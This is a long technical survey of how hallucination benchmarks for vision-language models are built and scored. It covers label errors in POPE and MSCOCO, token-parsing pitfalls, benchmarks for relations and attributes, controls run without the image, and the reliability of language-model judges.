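Label errors matter most when a system makes few errors of its own. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a way for models to decide where in an image to look, examined 234 answers that its system had settled on after a single look and that POPE had marked wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 were correct and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 clear mistakes.

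Yan and colleagues inspected samples from six benchmark sets and reported the share of valid items in each:

| Benchmark set | Task | Valid items |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | Yes/no questions | 0.90 |
| GAVIE | Free answers, scored by a language model | 0.88 |
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 0.84 |
| MMHal | Free answers, scored by a language model | 0.79 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.76 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.74 |

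RePOPE implies almost the same figure for POPE, about 0.85. The caption sets score lowest, but they were judged by a different standard, under which an item failed if its reference contained an error or left out a key object. Such omissions cause false alarms like those in OpenCHAIR. Yan and colleagues mainly blame errors inherited from MSCOCO. That fits POPE, but AMBER's makers labelled their own images, so this doesn't explain its errors.

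MSCOCO's labels miss many objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowdworkers relabel its 5,000 validation images, which raised the number of labelled objects from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from labelling the members of a group separately, and most of the missing objects were small. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images found that the original labels missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%.

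Few of these gaps affect POPE or CHAIR, which depend only on whether a category appears in the picture. If nine bananas are labeled, for example, a missing label for a tenth makes no difference. This probably explains why RePOPE found so few wrong "no" labels.

Double labels are more of a problem. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines within the same image, often with different labels for one object, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair. POPE could then count "yes" as the correct answer for both labels.

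### Hard questions and bad labels

The share of bad questions found in audits of other vision-language benchmarks varies widely. In *DatBench* (2026), a team at DatologyAI tested 27 models on questions from 33 datasets. When every model got a question wrong, the team asked GPT-5.2 whether the question or the answer key was at fault. The team discarded 42% of all spatial reasoning questions, mainly because the images had too little detail, but under 1% of questions about locating objects.

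Models can agree on an answer that contradicts the key and still be wrong, because they share mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMStar. On 134 of 1,500 questions, every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% by chance. The researchers therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for human review.

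Bad labels are a particular risk for benchmarks that keep only the questions models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose validation labels people have rechecked twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times its error rate.

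Human review can prevent many labeling errors. Guo estimates that about 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A are wrong. Its creators selected images that a model had misclassified, then had people choose the clear ones. DASH-B had a similar human check.

### Reading yes or no from the output

Even with a perfect answer key, a script has to work out what the model answered. It can search the generated text for "yes" or "no", or it can compare the scores the model assigns to the tokens for those words, in which case the choice of tokens matters a great deal.

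In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions. The model's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes", each with its own number: with or without a capital letter, and with or without a space in front. The answer comes after the label for the assistant's turn, so the model uses the versions with a space. It always produced token 3869 (" Yes") or 1939 (" No").

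One way of reading the answer compares tokens 3582 and 1217, which are "yes" and "no" in lower case without a space. The model never produced either of them. Comparing all eight tokens instead gives a different result for the same answers:

| Version | F1, two tokens | F1, eight tokens | Yes-rate, two tokens | Yes-rate, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.840 | 0.871 | 64.4% | 41.1% |
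| Popular | 0.796 | 0.850 | 70.7% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.761 | 0.822 | 76.0% | 45.2% |

On the adversarial version, the two-token comparison changed 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers to "yes". Of these changes, 660 made a correct answer wrong and 264 corrected a wrong one. The model therefore appeared to report 56% of absent objects as present, when it had reported 12%. F1 fell by only six points because the additional correct "yes" answers partly offset the new errors.

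The damage can be worse when someone reuses LLaVA-1.5's token numbers for another model. On the adversarial version, four other models scored as follows:

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | The model's own tokens | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
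| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL have different vocabularies, in which these token IDs do not stand for "yes" and "no". The eight-token comparison always produced "no", so its F1 was zero. With two tokens, the result was almost always "yes", and F1 was about 0.667.

Searching the text avoids the problem with token numbers but can pick up a "yes" from outside the model's answer. This happened on every question with InstructBLIP, because its decoded text did not begin with its answer. The score again fell to 0.667, although the model's actual F1 was 0.818.

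Similar failures occur outside POPE. Degtiarev and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano answered about 10% of MMStar's questions in prose that their script could not read. An earlier version of the script had also filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key, and fixing this increased the number of suspicious questions elevenfold. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark, the script could read about 94% or more of the answers from most open models but only 77% of those from Llama-4-Maverick. If unreadable answers count as wrong, that model cannot score above 77%.

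*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models on facial emotions, reports how much of the first token's probability goes to any form of yes or no. This is a useful safeguard for token comparisons, because if that share is small, the comparison is weak evidence of what the model would have answered.

A script can also read a yes or no correctly but ignore the explanation after it. Yan and colleagues found that models often give the right answer and then contradict it in the explanation. POPE gives such a response full marks even though it contains a hallucination.

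### One model, many baselines

Jayakumar and Thilak also compared six papers that test new methods with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version. The unmodified model's F1 ranges from 73.5 to 82.1 across the papers. The reported gains are 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.6, 5.8 and 10.8 points. Five of the six are smaller than the 6.1-point difference between the two ways of reading the answers.

The two papers with the lowest baselines report the two largest gains. With the new methods added, all six papers report scores between 80.0 and 84.4, a much narrower range than the baselines.

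None of the papers states how it read the answers, so Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any used the faulty comparison. They do not claim that any of the methods fails. Their own model ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may also have affected its score. The lowest published baseline is below even their misread score of 76.1, so misreading alone probably doesn't explain why that baseline is so low.

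Random sampling is another possible cause. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about a phone that is not in the picture. The model always answers no with greedy decoding, but with sampling it answers yes about once in eleven tries. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, another photo dataset, the model's accuracy was 80.9% with greedy decoding and 75.1% with sampling.

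Contrastive decoding methods such as VCD can look better than they are because they discard unlikely words before sampling, which brings the result closer to greedy decoding. When Yin and colleagues added only this step to ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, close to the 76.4% reached by the full VCD method.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in captions by newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIRs was 31.2% with sampling, 28.8% with VCD and 22.8% with plain greedy decoding.

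VCD also makes models answer yes more often. On POPE's random version, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. A crude rule that changed close calls to yes reached 89.6% accuracy. Nearly a quarter of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong or ambiguous, so some of the extra "yes" answers scored as correct may have been hallucinations.

Yin and colleagues' greedy baseline has an accuracy of 83.6% and a yes-rate of 42.6% on the adversarial version. These correspond to an F1 of 82.3, almost the same as Jayakumar and Thilak's 82.2. This suggests that an F1 of about 82 is normal for this model, and a much lower baseline needs an explanation.

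### Checking a published table

A reader can make several of these checks without running a model:

1. Work out the yes-rate if the table omits it. On POPE's balanced questions, it equals recall divided by twice the precision. For the misread LLaVA-1.5-7B answers, this gives 0.959 / (2 × 0.631), or 76%. Correctly read greedy answers from this model had yes-rates of 39 to 45% on MSCOCO images.
2. Be suspicious of an F1 of exactly 0 or 66.7. The model may really give the same answer every time, but the script may also have misread it.
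3. Compare the baseline with other papers' results for the same model and the same version of POPE. If it is unusually low, look at the final score as well as the gain.
4. Check that the baseline and the new method used the same prompt, decoding, numerical precision and way of reading answers. If neither the paper nor its code settles this, the size of the gain is uncertain.
5. Look for the share of unreadable answers and whether they counted as wrong.

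A reader who has the saved answers can also score them against RePOPE, the corrected set of POPE labels, without running the models again. *SpecLook* reports results with both sets, and its lead over a competing method on the adversarial version grew from 1.3 points with the original labels to between 1.6 and 1.8 with the corrected ones. If the corrected labels instead reverse the order of two models, the original POPE result is poor evidence that either one is better.

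## Testing attributes, counts and relations

Even with perfect labels, a POPE score would only show whether a model recognises which objects are present. Like CHAIR, it misses the "sits" and the blue cup in caption A of the kitchen example, and it would also miss a caption that put the bowl on the chair or mentioned two bowls.

### Why a longer list is not enough

Researchers could add relations to the list of objects, but the list would grow quickly. The kitchen's five labelled objects form 20 ordered pairs, and a pair can have several relations at once. For example, the woman can stand at the table, face it and lean on it. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted 11,335 different combinations of subject, relation and object in a benchmark of 11,651 questions.

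Existing labels cover few of these combinations. MSCOCO's captions contain an average of 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words, and about one caption in six has no relation word. Scene graphs, which list an image's objects with their attributes and relations, are more detailed but also incomplete. *HNC* (2026) describes an attempt to write false captions by replacing one relation in a scene graph with another. Many of the new captions did not contradict the image. A language model could not filter them out, because a bus driver inside a bus and one next to it sound equally sensible.

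Questions about fully labeled scenes can still have several correct answers. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes 600 questions about CLEVR, a set of scenes in which every object and spatial relation is labeled. An audit flagged 94 of the 150 relation questions, 70 because they could refer to more than one object and 24 because they had more than one correct answer. It flagged none of the 150 counting questions.

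### AMBER's yes/no questions

Yes/no questions avoid the need for a complete list. For AMBER, Wang and colleagues wrote 4,924 questions about absent objects, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations, all on the 1,004 images that they also used for captions. For each attribute, annotators recorded a correct and an incorrect value, such as "lie" and "run" for a dog. AMBER's templates would give questions like these for the kitchen:

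- State: "Is the cup blue in this image?"
- Number: "Are there two bowls in this image?"
- Action: "Does the woman sit in this image?"
- Relation: "Is there direct contact between the bowl and the chair in this image?"

These questions would test for all four errors. But the only relation AMBER tests is direct contact, so a model that confuses left and right can still get a perfect score.

The accuracies of five models from 2023 show how much the result depends on the type of question:

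| Model | Absent objects | State | Number | Action | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 89.6% | 76.5% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 83.5% | 79.3% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 71.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 80.2% | 76.0% | 72.4% | 86.7% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.5% | 68.5% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 49.9% | 56.3% | 63.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 was worse than Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP at rejecting absent objects but better at judging contact. The two tests also have different baselines. A model that always says no would score 100% on absent objects, because no is the correct answer to every question. On contact, the published precision and recall imply that about 59% of the correct answers are yes, so MiniGPT-4's 63.4% is only slightly better than always saying yes.

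The same calculation suggests a probable misprint. AMBER reports an accuracy of 58.6% for mPLUG-Owl2 on contact, but the model's precision and recall imply about 72%.

### Benchmarks built for relations

The benchmarks R-Bench (Wu et al., 2024), *MMRel* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2024) and *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2024) cover a wider range of relations. *MMRel* adds comparisons of size, and *Reefknot* compares three answer formats.

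| Benchmark | Questions | Images | Relations | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | 11,651 | 4,034 photographs from nocaps | Actions, positions | Yes/no |
| MMRel | About 22,500 | Visual Genome photographs and generated images | Actions, positions, comparisons | Yes/no, open |
| Reefknot | 21,880 | 11,084 Visual Genome photographs | Actions, positions | Yes/no, multiple choice, open |

For R-Bench, a language model wrote 24,897 questions from human captions, and people then discarded more than half of them. Common faults included wrong answers and questions that nobody could answer from the image.

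Wu and colleagues also asked POPE-style questions about objects in nocaps photographs. All four models did worse on relations than on objects. Qwen-VL's accuracy was 86.6% on objects and 79.2% on relations, and judging by its yes-rates, it accepted about 6% of absent objects but 27% of false relations. Part of this gap may come from how the false statements were chosen, since a language model wrote the false relations while POPE's rules picked the absent objects.

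R-Bench scores also depend on the proportion of questions whose correct answer is yes. This is about 65% for questions about whole images, so Wu and colleagues drew subsets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.2% on these subsets. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) gives 78.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two results probably describe the same behaviour, because applying the error rates from the balanced subsets to the full set gives about 79%.

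*When Relations Break* (2026) reports scores of 78 to 81% on R-Bench for four newer open models and 64.66% for a fifth, DeepSeek-Janus-7B. Janus scored exactly 64.66% again when the images were rotated 90 degrees in either direction. It was probably answering yes to every question, which makes 65% the baseline for judging the other scores.

MMRel (Nie et al.) creates false statements about position by swapping the two objects, so that "the dog is left of the cat" becomes "the cat is left of the dog". On real photographs, GPT-4o scored 94.8% on comparisons but only 59.1% on positions. It accepted 98% of the true statements about position and about 80% of the reversed ones, as calculated from the published precision. The paper reports 79.7% for GPT-4o on actions, but all four figures in that row also appear in the row for positions in generated images, so one of the rows is probably a copying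 mistake.

Published baselines on MMRel also vary. Nie and colleagues report 67.7% for LLaVA-1.5 on actions in real photographs, while the baseline in the 2026 paper on action relations is 50.3%. The newer paper's method raises that to 54.6%, still far below the earlier result for the unmodified model. This gain is difficult to interpret unless the newer paper used harder questions.

Reefknot shows how much the answer format matters. These are GPT-4o's error rates:

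| Relation | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions ("on", "behind") | 32.6% | 40.9% | 42.7% |
| Actions and states ("eating", "watching") | 26.3% | 11.5% | 48.8% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models consistently make more errors on positions than on actions, but GPT-4o made more errors on actions in open questions. Its low error rate on multiple-choice questions about actions may be partly because the wrong options were random and therefore often easy to rule out. The scoring of open questions can be too strict, because the software accepts an answer only if it and the label imply each other. If the label says "at the table", the software could reject "leaning on the table" even when both are true.

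### Scoring free descriptions

A model that correctly answers a question about a cup's colour may still get the colour wrong in a caption. AMBER doesn't score attributes or relations in the captions models write, because a model may not mention any. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by using separate prompts and images for objects, attributes and relations. It has 211 labelled images, with 27 to 50 for each of five categories.

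VALOR-Eval uses GPT-4 to extract the relevant statements from a description and then match them to the labels by meaning, so that "plaid shirt" matches "checkered shirt". It reports precision (called faithfulness) and recall (called coverage). A vaguer statement, such as "red clothes" for a red dress, counts as faithful but adds nothing to coverage.

Two of the ten models tested show why both scores are necessary:

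| Category | Emu2: faithfulness / coverage | GPT-4V: faithfulness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.2% / 14.1% | 61.6% / 38.8% |
| Colour and number of objects | 66.7% / 10.4% | 78.5% / 36.3% |
| Number of people and colour of clothes | 54.3% / 1.9% | 34.7% / 23.8% |
| Positions | 72.2% / 1.8% | 46.7% / 12.6% |
| Relative sizes | 87.5% / 12.3% | 51.6% / 28.5% |

Emu2 has the highest average faithfulness of the ten models and the lowest average coverage. Its 72.2% faithfulness on positions is weak evidence of spatial understanding, because it stated fewer than 2% of the labelled relations. GPT-4V's coverage of positions also looks poor, but the labels may exaggerate the problem because annotators recorded both "the bed is to the left of the table" and "the table is to the right of the bed". If these count as two labels, a description that mentions the relation once can cover only one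 of them.

Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose images in which an object appears without the objects that usually accompany it, and this choice affected which model scored higher. On 50 randomly selected images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.5% for faithfulness on objects and InstructBLIP scored 76.5%. On the deliberately chosen images, InstructBLIP was slightly ahead, with 74.5% against 72.1%.

VALOR-Eval could catch the blue cup and the extra bowl, but not the verb "sits", because it doesn't cover actions. It is also least dependable on positions. On InstructBLIP's descriptions, its faithfulness scores correlated with human judgments at 0.78 for positions and at least 0.91 for every other category.

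### Error rates by type

Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of their own, HQH, which has 4,000 open questions about Visual Genome photographs, and used a language model to compare the answers with the labels. The results below are for models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Object errors | Attribute errors | Scene errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% | 39.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.4% | 31.0% | 40.3% |
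| GLM-4V-9B | 32.7% | 25.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 52.6% | 30.6% | 38.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6% | 39.0% | 57.9% |

A low error rate on objects did not guarantee a low error rate on scenes. LLaVA-OneVision-7B made the fewest object errors of any model in the study, but Qwen-VL-7B, which got more than half of the object questions wrong, did slightly better on scenes.

The scene rate is only a rough guide to relations, because half of the scene questions are about positions and comparisons and the rest are about the surroundings and text in the image. The object rate also includes counts.

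More recent models still have uneven results. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), whose questions involve several images at once, gives these accuracies:

| Model | Existence | Counting | Attributes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 57.5% | 57.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4% | 28.0% | 39.9% | 52.6% |

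GPT-5 scored three points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on existence but more than eight points lower on counting. Someone who used the existence score to choose between them for counting objects would pick the worse one.

### Answering without the image

A model can often guess a relation from what is usual in the world. Nie and colleagues found that two older benchmarks, ARO and VL-Checklist, included false statements such as "the grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture. For their own benchmark, MMRel, they had GPT-3.5 write plausible alternatives, such as "man bakes cake" for a man eating one, and checked them by hand. They also collected 710 questions about unusual relations, on which LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.4%. True statements can be just as easy to guess, so Zheng and colleagues removed questions such as "Is the window on the wall?" from Reefknot.

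A more direct control is to rerun the benchmark without the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) combines this control with four versions of the question for each of 540 images, to separate the effect of the image from that of the wording. Many models answer even when they are given no image. When *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked what was visible in an image it had not supplied, GPT-5 chose "a person's arm" and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall.

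Results from runs without images need a correction for chance. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, report that models can answer over 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks of this kind correctly without an image, but random guessing alone gives 25% on questions with four options and 50% on balanced yes/no questions.

Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the effect of chance on MMStar, whose makers had tried to exclude questions that don't need the image. On average, three models were no more accurate with the image than without it on 20.2% of the questions. When the researchers shuffled the answers given without images among the questions, the figure was 17.0%, only 3.2 percentage points lower. Without the image, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, so a low score in such a run can reflect a refusal to guess.

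Ma and colleagues used the test to select questions for each model separately. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are unusual but possible. Each model first answers without the image, and the software drops the questions it gets right. On the rest, it measures accuracy with the image and how often the model repeats its earlier wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy with the image | Repeats its wrong answer |
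|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |

For all three models, the repeated answers make up 87 to 90% of the remaining errors. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the share would be about a third. Expectations therefore seem to explain most of these mistakes. However, the error rates don't apply to ordinary photographs, where expectations usually help.

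In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models were better at resisting their expectations. Within the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the share of repeated answers fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. These results contradict the researchers' own conclusion that larger models are no better at this.

Paired images offer another control. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, generated 300 pairs that differ in one detail, with equal numbers about counts, relations and attributes. One pair shows a chicken with two wings and a chicken with six. The model sees one image at a time and gets the same question for both, and the benchmark reports the share of its normal accuracy that it loses on the unusual images:

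$$\text{relative prior dependency} = \frac{\text{accuracy on normal images} - \text{accuracy on unusual images}}{\text{accuracy on normal images}}$$

In the yes/no version, a habit of answering yes can look like reliance on common sense. In the paper's examples, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", yes is always the common-sense answer, so a model that says yes to everything would get the worst possible score of 1. The multiple-choice version avoids this problem and reports how many of the errors on unusual images match the common-sense answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that follow expectations from other failures.

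Grading of counting questions can also distinguish small errors from large ones. *ReactBench* (2026) asks for both exact counts and ranges, so a model that counts 11 birds instead of 12 can score higher than one that counts three.

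## Grading answers with a language-model judge

A language-model judge could catch all four errors in caption A from the kitchen example (the posture, the blue cup, the knife and the curtain) by comparing the caption with the photograph or a good description of it. The judge can grade the whole answer or check each atomic claim, the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. It can use the image or only a text description. Each of these choices, as well as the choice of judge model, version and instructions, can change the measured hallucination rate, even when the questions and answers stay the same.

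### One grade for the whole answer

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions about photographs. It has 12 questions in each of eight categories, including attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counts, spatial relations and overall descriptions. The researchers designed the questions to make an early LLaVA model hallucinate, so the benchmark does not estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

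The original judge was GPT-4, which at the time accepted only text from outside developers. It read the question, the model's answer, a list of the objects in the picture and an answer written by a person. It then chose a grade, which *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) sets out in full:

| Grade | Informative? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
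| 5 | Very | No |
| 4 | Somewhat | No |
| 3 | Not | No |
| 2 | Very | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat | Yes |
| 0 | Not | Yes |

Papers report the mean grade and the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers graded below 3. The mean is hard to interpret because it combines accuracy with usefulness. A model that answers every question uselessly but without hallucinating has a mean of 3, as does a model that scores 6 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, but their hallucination rates are 0% and 50%. The hallucination rate, however, doesn't distinguish a useless answer of this kind from an excellent one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend pairing MMHal-Bench with a test of general answer quality.

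With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction. Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *DreamRealm* that their training method lowered the rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 47.9% to 27.1%, or from 46 answers to 26. That is a substantial change, but the rate of InternVL3.5-8B fell only from 29.2% to 28.1%, a difference of one answer.

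GAVIE, another early benchmark, grades the two qualities separately. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 give each answer one grade from 0 to 10 for relevancy (how well it follows the instruction) and another for accuracy (how well it fits the image). The judge reads short descriptions of regions in the image, typically about 21, with their coordinates, so GAVIE needs no human-written answer to each question.

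A reader cannot tell from an accuracy grade of 6 how many statements were false. The region descriptions also leave out details such as facial expressions, so Liu, Lin and colleagues had to remove questions about expressions when they generated training questions from the same kind of description. A judge with only this information could not check whether the woman in the kitchen is smiling.

### Checking one claim at a time

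Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, replaced the overall grade with a procedure in three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at its punctuation and keeps the parts that describe the image. It drops analysis, such as a remark that people usually iron clothes indoors.
2. ChatGPT breaks the remaining parts into atomic claims about objects, colours, counts, relations and other properties.
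3. A separate model that takes both image and text checks whether the image supports each claim.

The score is the share of claims that the image supports:

$$\text{FaithScore} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

In the paper's example, an answer about a man ironing clothes on the back of a car contains five claims, all correct, so it scores 100%. An answer that puts him on the front of the car gets one claim wrong and scores 80%. A second version of the score counts error-free descriptive parts instead of correct claims.

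Each step can introduce errors. ChatGPT correctly separated description from analysis in 91% of cases, compared with 70% for a small open language model. The best of the seven checking models, LLaVA-1.5, gave the right verdict on 85% of the claims. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, and a share $f$ of a model's claims is really false, the expected measured share is

$$0.85f + 0.15(1-f) = 0.15 + 0.7f$$

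A model with 10% false claims would then appear to have 22%, and one with 20% would appear to have 29%. The checker more than doubles the first rate and shrinks the gap between the models from ten points to seven, although it keeps them in the right order. Better checkers now exist, but any checker that makes mistakes causes the same distortion, which is largest for models that rarely hallucinate.

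Yan and colleagues use a simpler division in their HQH benchmark. The judge first decides whether the main answer means the same as the ground truth. It then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. For $N$ answers, let $\text{Ans}_i$ be the main answer to question $i$, $\text{GT}_i$ the ground truth and $\text{EH}_i$ the number of extra false claims. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

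$$\text{main hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{Ans}_i \not\equiv \text{GT}_i]$$

$$\text{extra hallucinations per answer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{EH}_i$$

$$\text{overall hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{Ans}_i \not\equiv \text{GT}_i \ \text{or}\ \text{EH}_i > 0]$$

Suppose a user asks what colour the cup in the kitchen is, and a model replies, "The cup is red. It is next to a knife." The main answer is right, but the added claim about the knife is false, so the reply counts towards the overall hallucination rate.

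The two parts can favour different models:

| Model | Main rate | Extra hallucinations per answer | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-V2 | 67.5% | 0.68 | 76.0% |
| MiniGPT-V2, with a question-answering tag | 62.2% | 0.04 | 62.2% |

GLM-4V-9B gave more correct answers than Qwen-VL-7B but added so many false remarks that its overall hallucination rate was higher. The last two rows show MiniGPT-V2 with and without a tag that marks the prompt as a question about an image, which keeps the reply to the point. Adding the tag removed about 95% of the extra hallucinations and lowered the overall rate by nearly 14 points, although the main rate fell by only five.

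### What a rate per claim rewards

Caption A contains ten claims: that there is a woman, a dining table, a cup, a bowl, a knife, a chair, a window and a curtain, that the woman sits at the table, and that the cup is blue. Caption B contains two, that there is a woman and that she is in a kitchen.

| Caption | Claims | False claims | False claims as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (detailed, with errors) | 10 | 4 (sits, blue, knife, curtain) | 40% |
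| B ("A woman in a kitchen.") | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The claim check describes caption A far better than CHAIR, which found only the knife. But caption B still scores better, even though it makes only two true claims and caption A makes six. Like CHAIRi, the rate rewards saying less, since adding any claim that might be false would worsen caption B's expected score.

A model can also lower its rate by adding safe claims. If caption A also mentioned a floor, a wall and eight other obvious and correct details, its rate would halve to 20%, though all its errors would remain.

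The rate also depends on how finely the software divides the text into claims. A coarser split of caption A might give six claims: a woman sitting at a table, a blue cup, a bowl, a knife, a chair, and a window with a curtain. Four of these are false, so the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Per-claim rates for two sets of answers are therefore comparable only if the same model split both sets with the same instructions.

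The instructions given to a judge can conflict with the scoring formula. *HumaniBench* (2025) defines its hallucination score as the percentage of an answer's factual claims that are unsupported. But its guidance to the judge also mentions the severity of errors, and reserves the "minor" band, scores of 10 to 29, for answers with a correct core and one or two slight inaccuracies. An answer with two claims, one of them slightly wrong, would score 50 by the formula but could fall in the "minor" band under the guidance.

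### A reference text or the image itself

A judge that reads only a reference answer cannot confirm anything the reference leaves out. In one MMHal-Bench example, the person who wrote the reference inferred from a welcome sign that a photograph shows an airport in Houston. A model replied that it shows the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, with several people and suitcases. Houston has more than one airport, so the reference neither supports nor rules out the name. The judge has no way to check the extra details, and the grade can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on whether it counts them as helpful or invented.

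*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that its authors disagreed with the judge's score in about 20% of the MMHal-Bench results they reviewed from their own experiments. The judge marked some valid answers as hallucinations, passed some answers that contained one, and often underrated how helpful an answer was. The 20% is only a rough figure because the authors reviewed common wins and losses instead of a random sample. They blamed the text-only reference for the errors and made a new version in which GPT-4o also receives the image.

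Yan and colleagues gave their judge only text, citing an earlier finding that a language model given a detailed description can judge better than one given the image. That finding may be out of date, since models have become much better at reading images. But a judge that is given the image may miss hallucinations that it shares with the model it grades. For example, if both models associate laid tables with knives, the judge may accept an answer that mentions a knife that isn't there.

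A judge given both the image and a reference answer may still ignore the image. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate apps from screenshots. It deliberately included valid answers that differ from the reference, such as pressing the system's back button instead of the arrow on the screen. A judge that only compares the answer with the reference gets these cases wrong.

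The judge's instructions also determine which parts of an answer count. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers about photographs that trick the eye. GPT-4o accepted a correct answer from InternVL3.5-14B that came with a false explanation, while the human graders rejected it. GPT-4o accepted the answer because its prompt told it to disregard intermediate reasoning and evaluate only the conclusion. For questions that ask why an illusion occurs, the prompt also allowed an answer with several explanations to pass if any one of them matched the reference. These rules can be reasonable for measuring whether a model reaches the right answer, but the resulting scores provide little information about hallucination, because the same false explanation would count as an error under HQH.

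### Grading the same models twice

Yan and colleagues also ran their repeat and rewording tests on three benchmarks with a judge, using GPT-4o for the grading. These are the correlations with the original scores:

| Benchmark | Questions | Same wording, repeated | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench (overall grade) | 96 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| GAVIE (overall grade) | 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| HQH (main answer and extra claims) | 4,000 | 0.998 | 0.986 |

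LLaVA-1.5-13B came first in both GAVIE runs, but three of the other four models in the first run's top five dropped out of the top five in the second. Yan and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to grade the degree of hallucination consistently and do better at specific factual decisions.

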